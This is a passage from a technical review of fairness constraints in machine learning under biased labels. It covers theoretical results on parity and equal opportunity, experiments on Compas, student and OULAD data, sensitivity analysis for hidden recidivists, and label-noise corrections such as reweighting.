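Even without a fairness constraint, the best achievable loss is of order α. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomising also helps in this case. It halves the lowest error a learner can guarantee against this kind of adversary, which is α / (1 − α) without randomising.

Equal opportunity is more fragile because it depends on people with positive labels, and a small group has few of them. In Blum and colleagues' construction, α is 1%, B is 10% of the population, half of each group is qualified, and a perfect rule exists. The adversary adds examples that look exactly like B's unqualified members but are labeled positive. The perfect rule then appears to select only 83% of B's positives, compared with all of A's. To equalize the rates, the learner can reject 17% of A's qualified people, which lowers accuracy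 by 7.6 points, or select all of B's unqualified people, which lowers it by 5.

Under equalised odds, the adversary can do far more damage if B's share of the population is no larger than α. It adds a copy of every record in B with the opposite label, so no rule can distinguish positives from negatives there. B's true and false positive rates must then be equal, and the constraint requires A's to be equal too. If half of A is qualified, the error rate in A is 50%.

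The favourable result for parity is about average accuracy, so a small group can still fare badly. In the example where B is 2% of the population, the randomised rule rejects a quarter of B's qualified people. Because it satisfies parity only on the corrupted data, it actually selects 37% of B, compared with 50% of A. The guarantee is also weak when errors are common. In the referral example, 20% of all labels are wrong, so the guarantee allows a loss of 2α / (1 − α) = 50 percentage points of accuracy, at least as much as random guessing would lose.

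## Experiments scored on less biased labels

The results so far come from theorems and invented examples, which specify the bias in advance. Testing them on data requires a biased label for each person to train on and a more accurate one to score against. Most datasets have only one label per person, so researchers have either added bias to the labels of an existing dataset or asked people to guess outcomes that were already known.

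### Simulated bias and a soft form of parity

Wick and colleagues added the label bias themselves. In one set of experiments, they simulated people whose true labels were unrelated to group membership, then derived biased labels from the true ones. In another, they used Compas, a dataset on criminal defendants, treating the record of who reoffended within two years as the true labels and adding bias to them. Because the recorded reoffending rates in Compas differ between groups, they also made a version of the data with equal rates by removing some people.

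Their constraint was a penalty in the training objective. The software minimises

prediction error on the labels + η × (average probability in A − average probability in B)²,

where the averages are the mean predicted chances of a positive label, and η sets how much equality counts. The penalty needs no labels, so they calculated it on a large set of unlabelled people. For comparison, they also tried the same penalty on the training data, and a method called reweighing, which makes some training examples count more than others so that group and label are unrelated in the weighted data.

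This penalty is a weaker requirement than statistical parity. Suppose the software gives half of group A a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and gives everyone in group B 0.49. The averages are 0.50 and 0.49, so the penalty is almost zero, but with a cutoff of one half the software selects 50% of A and nobody in B. Wick and colleagues checked for this by measuring fairness separately, as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates.

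The experiments measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected people who are positive with the share of positive people who are selected. On the biased labels, the fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than the unconstrained one, which is the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On the true labels they scored higher, and their lead grew as the label bias increased. The same happened in the version of Compas with equal groups.

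In the original Compas data, where the groups differ, the fairness methods lowered the F1 score on the true labels when label bias was light and raised it when label bias was heavy. This matches the examples with unequal groups.

In a further experiment, label bias stayed at 20% while positive examples from group B became increasingly rare in the training data. The unconstrained classifier favoured A, while reweighing and the penalty computed on the training data overcorrected and favoured B. Only the penalty computed on unlabelled people kept the ratio of selection rates close to one. The theory of Favier and colleagues explains these results.

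That penalty also raised the F1 score on the biased labels. A constraint cannot improve the best attainable fit to the target being optimised when the training and test data describe the same population. Here they described different populations, and the data on unlabelled people added information that the training sample lacked.

The simulations therefore confirm that the mechanism works with finite samples and an ordinary learning method, but they cannot show how often real bias takes the required form. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, objects that researchers who simulate bias often change labels arbitrarily within a group, whereas real discrimination also depends on people's other characteristics. The example of the managers who favoured referrals shows how this can matter. Lenders adds that developers who build the same assumptions into their data and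 their method will get unrealistically good results. Lenders also doubts that groups are equal in most real settings.

### Pupils' exam results and other people's guesses

Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, describe an attempt to collect data with realistic bias. They started with a public dataset of high-school pupils' backgrounds, study habits, free time and exam grades. Grades run from 0 to 20, and the true target is whether a pupil passed the final exam with a grade of at least 10.

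For the proxy target, the researchers asked people to predict each pupil's grade from a short description. The participants never saw the exam, so the researchers expected them to rely on stereotypes, in particular that boys are lazier and less mature. A preliminary study found such a bias, and the main study collected a prediction for every pupil. The predictions, converted into passes and fails, were biased against boys.

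Lenders gives three reasons for treating the exam results as fair between the sexes. Every pupil had a chance to sit the exam, whereas a rejected loan applicant never gets the chance to repay. Teachers usually mark exams against set criteria. And the pass rate for girls, 84.3%, was only 3.5% higher than the rate for boys. The last reason is the weakest, because recorded rates can be similar even when the true rates differ, as in the hospital example. Lenders also acknowledges that pupils differ in family support and access to tutors, so the results are a reasonable measure of who passed, but not of who would have passed with equal help.

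*Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), the full paper on this dataset, reports that some fairness methods that looked good under the usual evaluation did not do well when scored against the exam results. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) followed this up with a larger comparison in *ABCFair*. They trained a small neural network on the guesses for 856 pupils, using ten fairness methods, each at several strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits into training and test sets. They compared groups defined by sex and by parents' education.

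The fairer networks were less accurate when scored on the guesses but more accurate when scored on the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the exam results. A school that had only the guesses to choose a method with would therefore tend to choose badly.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022), an earlier study, found the same danger in choosing which examples to label next. It compared five methods for doing so. The method that picks the cases the model is least sure of had the smallest accuracy gap between men and women when scored on the observed labels, but the largest when scored on the outcome the researchers cared about.

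The pupil data come closest to a natural test of the argument for parity, because nobody designed the label errors to fit a model. But the test has several weaknesses.

The dataset is small. If a fifth of the pupils form the test set, for example, each split tests 171 of them, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same pupils and averaging over several splits both improve precision, but small differences between methods could still be due to chance.

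More than 80% of pupils passed, so a rule that passes everyone would be that accurate while satisfying statistical parity. If the participants were too strict with pupils in general, a method could come closer to the exam results just by passing more boys and more girls, without correcting any bias between them. A fair test of parity would need to compare each method with the rule that passes everyone.

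Seven of the ten methods can aim at equal selection rates. One of these sets a separate cutoff for each group after training, four act during training, and two change the features beforehand. Of the other three, one corrects suspect labels, one changes how many examples of certain groups the training data contain, and one trains the network against an adversary. The results support the general claim that pushing towards equality can improve true accuracy, but because the methods differ, they are less direct evidence for the exact constraint in the theorems.

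### Controlled bias in student records

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) report the most detailed experiments in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They looked for real datasets in which the groups have similar outcomes, treated the original records as the truth, and added one kind of bias at a time. They then trained models on the biased version and scored them on the original. This lets them compare kinds of bias, which they could not do with a dataset that has a single set of guesses.

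| Dataset | Students | Group B | B's share | B's pass rate compared with A's | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | Boys | 40.9% | 5.7 points lower | 84.6% |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | Boys | 50% | Equal | 81.2% |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | Men | 81.7% | 2.5 points lower | 48.2% |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | Men | 11.6% | 2.6 points lower | 48.7% |

The Student dataset comes from the same school records as the data with the guesses, so the two are not fully independent evidence. The researchers made StudentBalanced by randomly removing girls who had passed from Student until the groups matched. The OULAD datasets cover one science course and one social science course taught online.

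The experiments created label bias by subtracting a penalty from every score in group B, adding random noise to all scores, and applying the original pass mark. The penalty is a chosen fraction of half the range of scores. For example, if grades run from 0 to 20, the pass mark is 10 and group B is boys, a bias level of 0.3 lowers each boy's score by three marks. Boys who earned 10, 11 or 12 are then labelled as failing unless the noise raises their scores back to the pass mark.

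These errors are more realistic than uniform flips because they fall mainly on borderline cases. But a boy whose file predicts a high grade is less likely to lose his pass than one whose file predicts a narrow pass, so the bias still largely preserves the ranking within the group, which favors enforcing parity.

They also created three kinds of sampling bias:

- **Random selection** removes members of B regardless of their results.
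- **Self-selection** removes members of B with low scores more often than those with high scores, as when women apply for a job in a male-dominated field only if they are very well qualified.
- **Malicious selection** removes members of B who passed and members of A who failed.

For each kind of bias, they trained models at ten levels of intensity. The results below are for random forests, which combine many decision trees and were the most accurate and stable of the three model types they tried.

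#### What the bias does when nobody corrects it

Label bias did the most damage, reducing both accuracy and fairness. In OULADsocial, overall accuracy hardly changed because only 11.6% of the students were men, but separate results for each group showed the harm to the men. A firm that looks only at overall accuracy can miss severe errors about a small group, even if it has the true labels.

Random selection had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller. Self-selection and malicious selection also did little harm in the two large datasets, except at extreme levels, because the features in those datasets predict results well enough for the model to learn the right pattern from the students who remain. When Legast and colleagues removed the most informative features, the models relied more on gender, and both self-selection and malicious selection made them unfair.

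There is therefore often little accuracy for a constraint to restore when the only problem is missing people.

#### Which corrections worked

Legast and colleagues tested eight methods. Some change the training data and others change the model's decisions afterwards. The table gives the main results on the untouched labels. It leaves out one method that performed much like another in the table.

| Method | What it does | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
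|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights training examples so that group and label are unrelated | Mostly helped, but could lower accuracy when bias was heavy | Helped | Helped |
| Massaging | Changes borderline training labels until both groups have the same share of positives | Narrowed gaps, with mixed effects on accuracy | Created a gap in B's favour | Created a large gap in B's favour |
| Hiding the group | Removes group membership from the features | Helped, unless B was most of the population | Helped | Helped |
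| Reject option for parity | Changes uncertain decisions in B's favour to equalise selection rates | Worked best when bias was moderate or heavy | Created a gap in B's favour | Lowered fairness and accuracy |
| Reject option for equal opportunity | Does the same to equalise true positive rates | Narrowed gaps or left them alone, with mixed effects on accuracy | Helped in OULADstem, varied elsewhere | Widened gaps |
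| Equalised odds adjustment | Randomly changes decisions to equalise error rates | Any gains usually cost accuracy | Any gains usually cost accuracy | Any gains usually cost accuracy |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Gives some people their group's average prediction | Had no benefit | Harmed | Had no benefit |

Reject-option classification for parity is the method here closest to the constraint in the theorems, and it did best under label bias. Among the people the model is least certain about, it marks those from B positive and those from A negative. However, it lowered accuracy in StudentBalanced when bias was light. The examples suggest this may be because light bias leaves the model's decisions nearly correct, so changing them mostly introduces new errors.

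Scores on the biased labels gave almost the opposite impression. In OULADstem, the reject-option methods for parity and equal opportunity were the two best on the true labels but scored poorly on the biased ones. Massaging, hiding the group and the equalised odds adjustment scored well on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the true ones.

Group sizes probably explain much of this, because men make up 82% of OULADstem. In the example with strong and weak files, hiding the group works only if the flip rate is below 1/(2r), the same limit as for parity. In OULADstem, r is 0.82, so the limit is 61%, barely above the 50% limit for the software without any correction. In OULADsocial, r is 0.12, so hiding the group works at any flip rate below 100%.

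A related problem with massaging is that it usually changes equal numbers of labels in each direction, so the total number of positives stays at its biased level. If half of the men who passed OULADstem have a fail on record, the recorded pass rate is about 29% overall, although 48% really passed. Massaging brings men and women to the same rate of 29%, and a model that follows those labels is wrong about at least 19% of students. The reject-option method doesn't have to make equal numbers of changes in each direction. Since most of the uncertain cases are likely to be men, it changes more decisions to positive than to negative, which raises the overall selection rate towards the true one.

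Equal opportunity and equalised odds have a different problem, because this bias removes borderline passes first. The boys who still have a pass on record are the strongest ones, so a correct rule predicts a pass for a larger share of them than of the girls who passed. The correct rule therefore seems to favour boys when it is measured on the biased labels, and methods that equalise these apparent rates leave some of the bias in place. This does not happen to equal opportunity in Blum and Stangl's model, where every positive in B is equally likely to be flipped.

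#### Why parity failed when people were missing

The two methods that changed labels or decisions to achieve parity did badly under malicious selection. Suppose, for example, that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, half of each group is qualified, and the features determine who is qualified. Malicious selection removes half of B's qualified people and half of A's unqualified people from the data. That leaves 750 people in each group, of whom 500 are qualified in A but only 250 in B.

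Every label is correct, so a model could learn the right rule. The share of positive labels is 67% in A and 33% in B. Massaging brings both to 50% by marking 125 qualified people in A as negative and 125 unqualified people in B as positive. A rule that follows the new labels selects 37.5% of A and 62.5% of B in the whole population. True accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%, and the gap in selection rates rises from zero to 25 points.

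Reweighing also aims for parity in the dataset, but it doesn't change the labels. In B, it gives each qualified person a weight of 1.5 and each unqualified person a weight of 0.75. In A, it swaps these weights. The weighted data are then half qualified in both groups, as the population is. Equalizing the rates can therefore make the data more or less accurate, depending on the method.

Under self-selection, the members of B who remain are better than average, so the correct rule selects a larger share of B than of A in the dataset. Massaging and the reject-option methods can only raise B's selection rate and lower A's, so they cannot reduce this gap and often widen it. Legast and colleagues conclude that such a method can correct only the type of bias its designers had in mind.

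#### How far the results support parity

Legast and colleagues say their results show no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when the test labels are unbiased, and several methods did improve both. But they chose datasets with small gaps between groups, so a model that approaches the true labels must also approach parity. They left the original Student dataset out of the comparison of methods because its gap of 5.7 points was too large for their assumption of equal groups. The experiments therefore do not test parity when the gap between groups is large, which is where the case for it is most doubtful.

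They also left out methods that impose a constraint during training, because such methods can select weaker members of a group over stronger ones. The theorems are about this kind of training, although they assume that the software finds the best-fitting rule. The success of the reject-option method is evidence that equalising selection rates can help, but it does not show whether a constrained learner would have made the same decisions.

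### How much accuracy there is to regain

A constraint can restore only the accuracy that the biased labels took away, and that amount varies greatly. Ceccon and colleagues flipped the disadvantaged group's positive labels in existing datasets and measured how much accuracy fell, scored on the original labels. They did not test a parity constraint. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The table gives their results for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, except for the chest X-rays, where they used a neural network.

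| Dataset and group B | Balanced accuracy, no flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | B's true positive rate, no flips | B's true positive rate, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 77% | 76% | 73% | 73% | 53% | 5% |
| Compas, African-American defendants | 67% | 68% | 58% | 55% | 68% | 7% |
| Folktables, people who are not white | 73% | 73% | 72% | 72% | 79% | 66% |
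| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 66% | 68% | 70% | 70% | 82% | 54% |
| Chest X-rays, women | 64% | 65% | 61% | 59% | 44% | 3% |

In Adult, the share of high-earning women the model found fell from about half to almost none, but balanced accuracy fell by only four points. Women are about 15% of the high earners in the data, so they have little effect on it. In Compas, the biased group is larger, and the true positive rate for white defendants also fell, from 85% to 22%. Balanced accuracy fell by 12 points, to not much better than guessing.

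In the German data, balanced accuracy rose although the true positive rate fell in both groups, so the true negative rate must have risen by more. The original model approved more than half of the applicants who were bad risks, and the false negatives in the training data happened to make it more selective. A constraint that undid that effect could lower balanced accuracy, even though the false negatives had made the labels worse.

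The original labels also help identify datasets where parity would be a poor remedy. In the earlier example with a yes-or-no target and no residual error, parity helps only if the rate of positives in group B is more than half the rate in group A. In Adult, 11% of women and 31% of men earn more than $50,000. The women's rate is less than half the men's, so by this rule parity would lower accuracy on the original labels however heavy the added bias. In Compas, 48% of African-American and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend, according to the records. Parity could therefore improve accuracy there if the added bias were heavy enough, which fits what Wick and colleagues found.

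Predictions from real features still have some error, so these are only rough guides. They also assume the original labels are correct, although the Compas labels leave out undetected crimes.

Leaving group B out of the training data is sometimes the simplest alternative to a constraint. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive labels, leaving B out narrowed the gap in true positive rates in six of eight comparisons, though several of the differences could be due to chance. Legast and colleagues found that it could also help under self-selection and malicious selection, if enough good data remained for group A. As in the example with diplomas and apprenticeships, this depends on the features having the same meaning in both groups.

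### Images, and a study that found almost no gain

Two recent studies used photographs of faces. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the 2026 study of models that outline objects, also tested ways to correct the bias. A fairness penalty, adversarial training and a method that aligns the groups' features gave little or no improvement. Only one approach consistently narrowed the true performance gap at both levels of bias it examined.

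This is a useful warning against treating fairness methods as a general cure for bad labels. It is weaker evidence about statistical parity, because the gap is in the quality of the outlines, and an outline is not a decision to select or reject someone.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used human labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open. These labels are subjective, and their errors were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones and whether the picture was blurry. The researchers modeled these sources of error explicitly instead of imposing a constraint. When scored on less biased labels, this approach improved F1, but by less than their best-case baseline did.

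It also moved the gaps in selection rates towards their values in the less biased labels. Enforcing parity would have pushed them towards zero, which is the wrong target if, for example, people who smile have their mouths open more often. Correcting for one attribute did not remove the bias associated with the others, so the method worked better when it modelled several sources of error together.

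## How one could know the labels are biased, and repairs to the labels themselves

The researchers in these experiments could score predictions against better labels because they had added the bias themselves or collected a second label. Most firms have only one label per person, and very different facts could produce the same labels.

### Two worlds with identical data

In the example with equal groups, 500 people in group B have strong files, and the managers rated 200 of them suitable and 300 unsuitable. One explanation is that all 500 are qualified and the managers misjudged 60% of them. Another is that the managers judged everyone correctly and only the 200 are qualified, perhaps because the managers learned things in interviews that aren't in the files.

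Every file, group and rating is the same in both worlds, so a training method that uses only these will produce the same software in both. Parity raises true accuracy from 75% to 100% in the first world but lowers it from 90% to 85% in the second. Jiang and Nachum state the general point that no one can learn the true labels from biased ones alone without further assumptions.

The firm does not need to know exactly how many people the managers misjudged to tell whether parity helps. The rules with and without parity differ only in how they treat B's 500 strong files. Suppose that x of the 300 people rated unsuitable are qualified. Selecting all 500 is then correct for 200 + x people, and rejecting them all is correct for 300 − x. Parity therefore helps if x is more than 50, which is one in six of the 300. At exactly 50, B has half as many qualified people as A, which is the break-even point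 from the earlier example with unequal groups.

### Evidence from outside the training data

The firm could get the most direct evidence by giving a random sample of the 300 a work test, which would serve as a second, better label. Everyone would pass in the first world and nobody in the second. If 15 out of 30 passed, the estimated pass rate for the 300 would be 50%, with a standard error of about 9 points. That is well above the one in six at which parity starts to help.

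The sample has to include people with bad ratings. Firms usually learn how well their own hires perform, but the 200 people rated suitable are qualified in both worlds. A firm that followed only them would find every good rating correct and learn nothing about the other 300. To check the bad ratings against later outcomes, it would have to hire some people despite their ratings or find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere.

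*FairLabel*, a paper on correcting labels automatically, calls manual correction impossible for real datasets because the detailed information behind past loan and job decisions is no longer available. Defrance and colleagues want researchers to create more datasets with two labels per person, so that others can measure a method's real effect on accuracy.

A small set of good labels can also improve the training itself. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) tested this on software that detects toxic comments, using a neural network's labels to imitate noisy human ones. Models fine-tuned on clean labels were best at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. But no model was best on every fairness measure, and on one measure, ignoring the noisy labels altogether produced the least bias. The study covered one dataset and one type of model.

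Researchers can measure evaluators' bias by sending out matched applications, which are identical except for a detail, usually the name, that suggests the applicant's group. Blum and Stangl cite Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) as evidence that evaluators can score one group's résumés lower. Suppose that managers always rate qualified applicants from A suitable, but rate identical applicants from B suitable only 40% of the time. The flip rate is then 0.6, and B's 200 suitable ratings imply 200 / 0.4 = 500 qualified people. If the managers rated B's qualified applicants suitable 80% of the time, the same 200 ratings would imply 250 qualified people, and parity would neither help nor harm.

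This calculation is valid only if the applicants match in everything relevant to the job, not just in their files. In the second world, a strong file from B is a weaker sign of competence than a strong file from A. A manager who knew this and saw only the files might rate identical files differently and still be right on average. The experiment would correctly show that the manager used group membership, but not that the ratings understate B's competence.

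Evidence about whole groups can be enough for enforcing parity, because parity does not require individual labels. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys which suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. These surveys provide evidence about the true gap in offending, though they cannot identify who offended. For violent crime, according to the same paper, the limited evidence suggests that differences in law enforcement are not a major factor in arrests. A firm or court would therefore need separate evidence for each kind of label.

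### How much bias would change the verdict

If the evidence does not settle how biased the labels are, an analyst can ask how much bias would overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for tools that predict reoffending. These tools use rearrest as the label, which misses "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being caught.

They applied it to the risk tool Compas. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Compas wrongly rated Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated them low risk less often. Critics replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were rearrested equally often regardless of race. Both sides used rearrest as the outcome.

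To keep the explanation simple, Fogliato and colleagues assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit and that the records for Black defendants are correct. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Sort the white defendants into four cells, according to whether the tool rated them high risk and whether the police rearrested them.
2. Suppose that a share k of all white defendants are hidden recidivists.
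3. Move them from the cells for people who did not reoffend to the cells for people who did. The records do not show how many of them the tool rated high risk, so consider every possible split.
4. Recalculate the tool's error rates for each split. The extremes occur when the tool rated all the hidden recidivists high risk or all of them low risk.
5. Increase k from zero until the conclusion about fairness changes.

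For example, let R be the share of white defendants whom the police rearrested and M the share whom they rearrested although the tool had rated them low risk. The true false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk, must be between

M / (R + k) and (M + k) / (R + k).

In the Compas data, R is about 39% and the recorded false negative rate is 48%, so M is about 19%. If k is 12%, white and Black defendants reoffend at the same rate, and the true false negative rate for white defendants could be between 37% and 60%. Their recorded false positive rate is 23%, but the true rate could be between 4% and 29%.

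Some commentators had attributed the unequal error rates to unequal reoffending rates. Fogliato and colleagues found that if the true reoffending rates were equal, most ways of dividing the hidden recidivists between high and low risk ratings would make the gaps in error rates wider than the recorded ones. The gap in false negative rates narrows only if the tool rated more than 52% of the hidden recidivists high risk, and the gap in false positive rates narrows only if it rated fewer than 23% of them high risk, so the two gaps cannot both narrow.

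A small number of hidden recidivists could overturn the finding that Compas is calibrated. In one statistical test, a hidden share of 4% could be enough, and at 7% the tool might fail whatever the hidden recidivists' scores were. In another test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough if they all had a score of 8 out of 10, where the recorded rearrest rates already differed most. Thirty were enough when the researchers allowed no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score to be hidden.

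The analysis can also overturn a finding of unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues used Pennsylvania sentencing records to build a tool that overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. The tool would be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. They would make up 6.9% of all white reoffenders.

These numbers are small because they are calculated by placing the hidden recidivists wherever they change the result most, so a verdict that looks fragile may still be right. Without further assumptions, the range of possible results can be too wide to be useful. For white defendants, Compas's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender) is 0.69 according to the records. With a hidden share of 12%, it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Assuming that every white reoffender had the same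 chance of escaping arrest would narrow the range.

The threshold of one in six for B's strong files is the same kind of result. The firm can use it to work out how many people must have been misjudged for parity to be worthwhile, but it needs other evidence to find out whether that many were.

### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

If the firm knows the flip rates, it can correct for the bias without any fairness constraint. Training a model usually means minimising a loss, which measures how bad each prediction is. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, replaces the usual loss with one whose average over the random flips equals the usual loss on the true labels.

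As before, let ν be the chance that a true positive is recorded as negative, and let ω be the chance that a true negative is recorded as positive. For a given prediction, let L₁ be the loss if the person is truly positive and L₀ the loss if the person is truly negative. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ω)L₁ − νL₀] / (1 − ν − ω) for a recorded positive, and

[(1 − ν)L₀ − ωL₁] / (1 − ν − ω) for a recorded negative.

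The two flip rates must add up to less than one.

For B's strong files in the first world, ν is 0.6 and ω is zero. If each mistake has a loss of 1, the formula gives a corrected loss of −0.6 / 0.4 = −1.5 for selecting a person rated suitable and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for rejecting one. For a person rated unsuitable, the loss is still 1 for selecting and 0 for rejecting. Selecting all 500 people therefore gives a total of 200 × (−1.5) + 300 × 1 = 0, and rejecting them all gives 200 × 2.5 = 500, which are the true numbers of mistakes.

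The same result follows from moving the cutoff. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the best rule for the true labels selects a person if the probability of a positive recorded label exceeds

(1 − ν + ω) / 2.

With a flip rate of 0.6, the cutoff for B falls from 50% to 20%, so the strong files, at 40%, pass. The cutoff for A stays at 50%, so correcting B's labels does not change decisions about A.

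The corrected loss can give higher true accuracy than parity. In the example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, at a flip rate of 0.6, parity raised true accuracy only from 62.5% to 70.4%, because its compromise cutoff was too strict for both groups. The corrected loss restores the right cutoff in B and raises true accuracy to the full 75%. It also works when the groups truly differ. In the yes-or-no example with 600 applicants from A and 400 from B, where 50% of A and 30% of B are qualified, true accuracy is 92% under parity and 100% with the corrected loss.

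The flip rates are hard to find out. If the firm assumes a rate of 0.6 in the second world, where the managers made no mistakes, the software selects all of B's strong files and true accuracy falls to 85%, as it does under parity. The firm could calculate the flip rate from its own data if it knew that everyone with a strong file was qualified, but that is the fact in dispute. It also cannot choose the rate by testing the software on ratings held back from training, because in both worlds the software scores 90% on those ratings without the correction and 85% with it.

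Knowing the correct flip rates is not enough if the errors also depend on something else in the file. In the example where managers favoured referrals, they rejected 60% of B's qualified people and accepted 20% of the unqualified ones. Putting those averages into the formula gives a cutoff of 30%. The software then selects everyone in B with a referral and nobody without one, so its true accuracy is 75%, the same as under parity.

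The correction also makes the software more sensitive to random variation in small samples, because the divisor 1 − ν − ω shrinks as the flip rates rise, so each recorded positive counts for more. With enough data, this effect can be small. On one simulated dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods achieved over 88% accuracy on the true labels with 40% of the training labels corrupted.

#### Correcting a fairness constraint as well

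Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, extend the approach to groups with different flip rates. They warn against imposing equal opportunity or equalised odds on noisy labels without a correction. In an experiment on the Adult income data, they flipped 30% of women's labels in both directions and left men's labels alone. Requiring equal true positive rates on these labels lowered accuracy from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men. Men were affected too because the constraint ties their true positive rate to the women's, which was calculated from the flipped labels.

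They therefore correct the constraint too. Their formula for a group's true positive rate is

(1 − ν) × (recorded true positive rate) + ν × (recorded false positive rate).

The formula's derivation assumes that once we know a person's recorded label, the prediction gives no further information about the true label. This assumption fails in the example with strong and weak files. A rule that selects B's strong files selects everyone rated suitable and 37.5% of those rated unsuitable. At a flip rate of 0.6, the formula gives a true positive rate of 62.5%, but the rule selects every qualified person in B.

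If the flips do not depend on the features, a different calculation gives the right answer. The share of the group that is both selected and truly positive equals

(share selected and recorded positive − ω × selection rate) / (1 − ν − ω).

In the example this is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Half of B is qualified, so the true positive rate is 100%.

Wang and colleagues' other method, a version of "peer loss", needs less information about the flip rates. It measures how often a rule disagrees with people's own labels and subtracts how often it disagrees with labels drawn at random from other people in the same group. A rule that selects B's strong files disagrees with 30% of B's own labels and 50% of random ones, a difference of −20 percentage points. A rule that rejects everyone in B disagrees with 20% of both, a difference of zero. The method chooses the rule with the lower difference, so it selects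 the strong files.

In this simple form, the method assumes that half of each group is truly positive. If only a fifth of B were qualified, as in the second world, the right amount to subtract would be zero. The firm still has to know something about the true gap, but here it uses that knowledge to choose a setting in the loss.

### Reweighting the examples

Blum and Stangl's other remedy is to keep the labels but count B's recorded positives more heavily. The weight, Z, makes the ratio of positives to negatives in B equal to the ratio in A. If p is A's share of positives and label bias is the only problem,

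Z = [1 − p(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − p)].

The firm doesn't need to know ν, because it can calculate Z from the recorded ratios. In the example with equal groups, A has 500 positives and 500 negatives, while B has 200 and 800, so each of B's positives counts four times to match A's ratio. B's strong files then have a weight of 800 for selection and 300 against. The weak files have no positives, so the software still rejects them, and true accuracy is 100%.

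Blum and Stangl prove that in their model this weight leads to the right decisions at any flip rate below 100%. The proof sets no limit on B's share of the population, unlike their result for equal opportunity. When B made up 90% of the applicants, parity led the software to reject everyone, and true accuracy fell to 50%. The ratios in that example are the same as before, so Z is again four. Reweighting therefore selects exactly the qualified people. Each group's decisions depend on that group's weighted data, so the errors in B cannot outweigh the correct labels in A.

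Reweighting, like parity, assumes that the groups have equal shares of qualified people. In the second world, Z is still four, and true accuracy falls to 85%.

Reweighting can also fail when people are missing from the data as well as mislabelled. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of B is qualified and two thirds of the unqualified people are missing. Suppose B has 1,200 people, of whom 300 are qualified. Only 300 of the 900 unqualified people remain in the data, which leaves 600 people in total. If the managers misjudge half of the qualified people, 150 of the 600 are rated suitable. That is 25%, the same as in A, so Z is one and reweighting changes nothing. Yet B's strong files are evenly split between suitable and unsuitable ratings, and any further bias leads the software to reject them all.

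Equal opportunity solves this problem. The right rule satisfies the constraint because it selects everyone rated suitable in both groups, and rejecting B's strong files would mean rejecting A's as well. Parity also works if the firm measures selection rates among all applicants. But in the sample, the right rule selects 25% of A and 50% of B, so parity measured there would exclude it.

### Inferring the weights from a fairness condition

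Jiang and Nachum's method finds the weights by trial and error. The firm specifies a fairness condition, such as parity, that it believes the true labels satisfy. Jiang and Nachum assume that the recorded labels stay close to the true ones. Under that assumption, bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, and the right weights undo that multiplication.

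The factor is unknown, so the software searches for it:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Compare the model's rate of positive predictions in the disadvantaged group with its overall rate.
3. If the group's rate is too low, increase the weight of the group's positive examples and reduce the weight of its negative ones.
4. Train the model again, and repeat. Jiang and Nachum used 100 rounds.

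They prove that weighted training is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a different mix of people. They also show that a sufficiently flexible model can still approach the true probabilities as the data grow, despite the changed mix. The general guarantee is weak if there are many features. With ten features, halving the error bound takes about 17 million times as much data. They prove a better guarantee for data with a simpler underlying structure.

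The example with trade certificates shows what happens when the assumption about the bias is slightly wrong. At a flip rate of 0.4, the managers rated 48% of B's certificate holders suitable and 12% of the others. Multiplying the odds by about 2.8 brings the average chance in B up to 50%, the same as in A. The estimated chances become 72% and 28%, but the true ones are 80% and 20%. The software correctly selects the certificate holders, but a firm that used the probabilities themselves, for example to set insurance premiums, would be using inaccurate ones.

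Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". They required the software to predict "2" about 10% of the time, the true rate.

| Training method | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Biased labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 97.00% |
| Biased labels, constraint imposed during training | 94.05% |
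| Biased labels, adjustment after training | 89.79% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |

All three corrections used the same fact about the true rate, yet their results differ by more than seven points. Even if a condition is correct, how a firm imposes it can therefore greatly affect the results.

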